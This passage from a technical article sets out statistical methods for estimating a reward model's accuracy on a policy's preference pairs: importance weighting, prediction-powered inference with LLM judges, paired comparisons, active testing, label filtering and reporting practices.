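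A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the old policy wrote lists in 0.1% of its responses and the current one writes them in half. A sample of 1,000 old pairs has about a one in seven chance of containing no lists. If it contains none and the policies differ in no other way, every pair gets a weight of about 0.25, and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. But the estimate leaves out the three quarters of the current policy's pairs that include a list. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1. It is 0.975 in the first example and 0.25 in this one.

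Adding labelled pairs from the current policy limits how large the weights can get. If half the labelled pairs come from the old policy and half from the current one, the developer can weight each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its average probability under the two policies, so no weight can exceed 2. With long responses, though, most old pairs would get weights near zero, so nearly all the information would come from the new labels.

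### Adding machine labels

A language model can cheaply judge thousands of the policy's pairs, but its labels give a biased estimate of accuracy, while a small set of human labels gives a noisy one (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the human labels to correct the judge's average error.

Suppose people label 400 random pairs from the policy, and a judge labels those 400 and another 5,000. For each set of labels, we calculate how often the reward model matches them. Then

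estimate = match with people on the 400 + λ × (match with judge on the 5,000 − match with judge on the 400)

The number λ controls how much the judge's labels count. In this made-up example, the reward model agrees with the human labellers on 66% of the 400 pairs. It agrees with the judge on 79% of the same pairs and 78% of the other 5,000. The judge and the labellers agree on 75% of pairs.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
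|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 78.0% | 0.6 points, plus a large bias |
| People only | 66.0% | 2.4 points |
| Both, λ = 1 | 65.0% | 2.5 points |
| Both, λ = 0.44 | 65.6% | 2.2 points |

Relying fully on the judge's labels (λ = 1) is slightly worse than ignoring them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a formula for the best λ, which is 0.44 here. It also shows that with the best λ, the combined estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone, however poor the judge is. In practice, the developer must estimate λ from the same human labels, which adds some error when there are few of them.

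If the judge labels far more pairs than people do, the share of human labels saved is about ρ², the squared correlation between the two kinds of match. In the example, ρ² is 0.17 and the saving is 15%, since people alone would have to provide about 470 labels for the same precision. To save half the labels, the judge would have to match individual human labels about 87% of the time. In the MT-Bench study, people matched each other only 81% of the time, even with ties excluded.

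*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) reports similarly modest savings from using this approach to estimate how often one chatbot beats another. Using GPT-4 or one of three existing reward models as the judge saved 5.7% to 12.2% of human labels. A Skywork reward model fine-tuned on comparisons between other chatbots saved 24.8% on Chatbot Arena and 12.6% on MT-Bench. The savings closely matched ρ², so a developer can label a small pilot sample to predict whether a judge will be worth using.

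The judge may share the reward model's biases, such as a preference for length. This doesn't bias the combined estimate, because the human labels correct for it. But the human-labelled pairs have to come from the same policy as the pairs that only the judge labels. If people label pairs from an old checkpoint and the judge labels pairs from the current one, the correction may be wrong.

### Comparing two reward models

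Developers often only need to know which of two reward models is better. Testing both on the same pairs takes far fewer labels than testing each separately, because a pair that both models rank the same way adds nothing to the difference between them. The variance of the estimated difference is

(disagreement rate − difference²) / number of pairs

Suppose one reward model is right on 68% of the policy's pairs, the other is right on 65%, and they disagree on 20%. To estimate the difference to within ±3 points:

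| Design | Human labels |
|---|---|
| A separate sample of pairs for each reward model | 3,800 |
| The same pairs for both | 850 |
| The same pairs, labelling only those they rank differently | 170 |

In the last row, the developer still samples 850 pairs and runs both reward models on them, but has people label only the 170 or so on which the models disagree. This gives the difference in accuracy between the models, but not either model's own accuracy.

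Gao and colleagues found that testing translation systems on the same source texts was also generally more efficient, although they proved that this depends on how the systems' scores vary together. Using the same pairs has an extra advantage for reward models, because one human label on a pair serves both models, while each translation needs its own score.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Labeling only the pairs that a single reward model is least certain about makes its accuracy look lower than it is, because such examples tend to be harder than average, as Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing*. They still label informative examples more often, but they choose them at random with known probabilities and give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

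Suppose two reward models disagree on 2,400 of a policy's 10,000 pairs. A developer labels 500 of the disputed pairs and 500 of the undisputed ones, and finds that one model is right on 50% of the disputed pairs and 93% of the undisputed ones. The unweighted average is 71.5%. Each labeled disputed pair represents 4.8 pairs in the full set, and each labeled undisputed pair represents 15.2. Weighting the labels by these numbers gives a corrected estimate of 82.7%. Its standard error is 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs.

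The correction works only if every pair has some chance of selection. If a rule always selects the most uncertain pairs, the others never get labeled, and no weighting can recover the overall accuracy. The correction is also impossible for a public dataset if its creators didn't record how they chose the pairs.

Active testing has had mixed results. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to predict where the tested model would do badly. On text classification tasks, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with labelling the same number of random examples. It did poorly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset, probably because a wrong label on an apparently easy example produces a large error and also gets a large weight. Preference labels are often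 noisier than classification labels, so this could be a serious problem for reward models.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this kind of weighting did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. They had more success grouping questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied over ten attempts at each question. They sampled at random within each group, taking more labels from groups where they expected results to vary more. This saved 22.9% of labels on average, but they tested it only on benchmarks with checkable answers.

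For a reward model, the saving depends on finding pairs that the model almost always ranks correctly. If the policy's pairs match the earlier table of groups in mix and accuracy, the best division of labels saves only about 4%, because results are nearly as unpredictable at 70% accuracy as at 58%. If the reward model were right on 98% of half the pairs and 55% of the rest, the saving would be about 43%. If a policy's responses are all much alike, probably few of its pairs are that easy to rank.

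These methods can also be combined. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) builds on a version of prediction-powered inference in which people label the cases where the machine is least certain, but cautions that this uncertainty is hard to measure. Combining methods doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed any further. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that after grouping, estimates that also use machine predictions perform about as well as those that don't.

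No published study seems to use active testing to estimate a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs, or prediction-powered inference to estimate that accuracy on a policy's outputs. The closest work evaluates the language models that write the responses. Zhou and colleagues used reward models to estimate win rates, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks language models when earlier results influence which models people compare next. These statistical methods should also work for reward models, but how many labels they would save is unknown.

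### How filtering changes the target

Researchers often remove ties, uncertain labels or pairs on which people disagree. In the summarization project, the researchers estimated how confident each labeller had to be before they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time. They kept only labels above that confidence level in the validation set they used to choose between reward models. This makes the labels more reliable, but the accuracy figure then covers only pairs that people felt confident about.

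Filtering can also hide a change during training. Suppose a reward model matches 80% of confident labels and 56% of the others, and training makes the policy's responses more alike:

| Policy | Pairs with confident labels | Accuracy on those pairs | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 70.4% |
| After training | 35% | 80% | 64.4% |

Accuracy on all pairs falls by 6 points, but someone who looks only at confident labels sees no change.

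Filtering comparisons by prompt, such as keeping only requests in English, narrows the target to a set of outputs that the developer can identify later with the same filter. Filtering by label doesn't define such a set, because the reward model will still have to score responses that people would have found hard to compare.

Successive filters can greatly reduce the share of judgements that an accuracy figure covers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started with 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to memory. It collected 972 judgements, removed 151 for quality, and then left out 148 ties and 382 slight preferences. The reported accuracy of 72.8% therefore covers 291 judgements, or 30% of those collected, on pairs already selected for being different. On the quarter of these where the reward model was most confident, accuracy was 88.8%.

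### What to report

A reader can use the following facts to tell which pairs an accuracy figure describes and how far to trust it. The entries are made up.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Source models | Both responses from checkpoint 400 of the policy |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, up to 500 tokens |
| Prompts and selection rule | 1,054 random training prompts, one random pair each |
| Exclusions | 84 ties (8%), no other pairs |
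| Accuracy and interval | 65% ± 3 on 970 pairs, one label each |
| Repeat-label agreement | 72% ± 6 on 200 pairs that a second person labelled |
| Results by source | 65% on the policy's pairs, 74% on pairs from other models |

If the developer reweighted the pairs, the report should also give the effective sample size and the average weight.

Results by source are easier to interpret next to a simple baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same model wrote both responses in each pair, one with the person's memories and one without. For each model, the baseline either always picks the response written with memories or always picks the one written without them, and it doesn't read the responses.

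| Model that wrote both responses | Baseline | Reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 66.0% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 75.0% | 4.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 82.2% | 6.6 points |

The reward model was least accurate on GPT-5.2's pairs, but that is where it improved most on the baseline.
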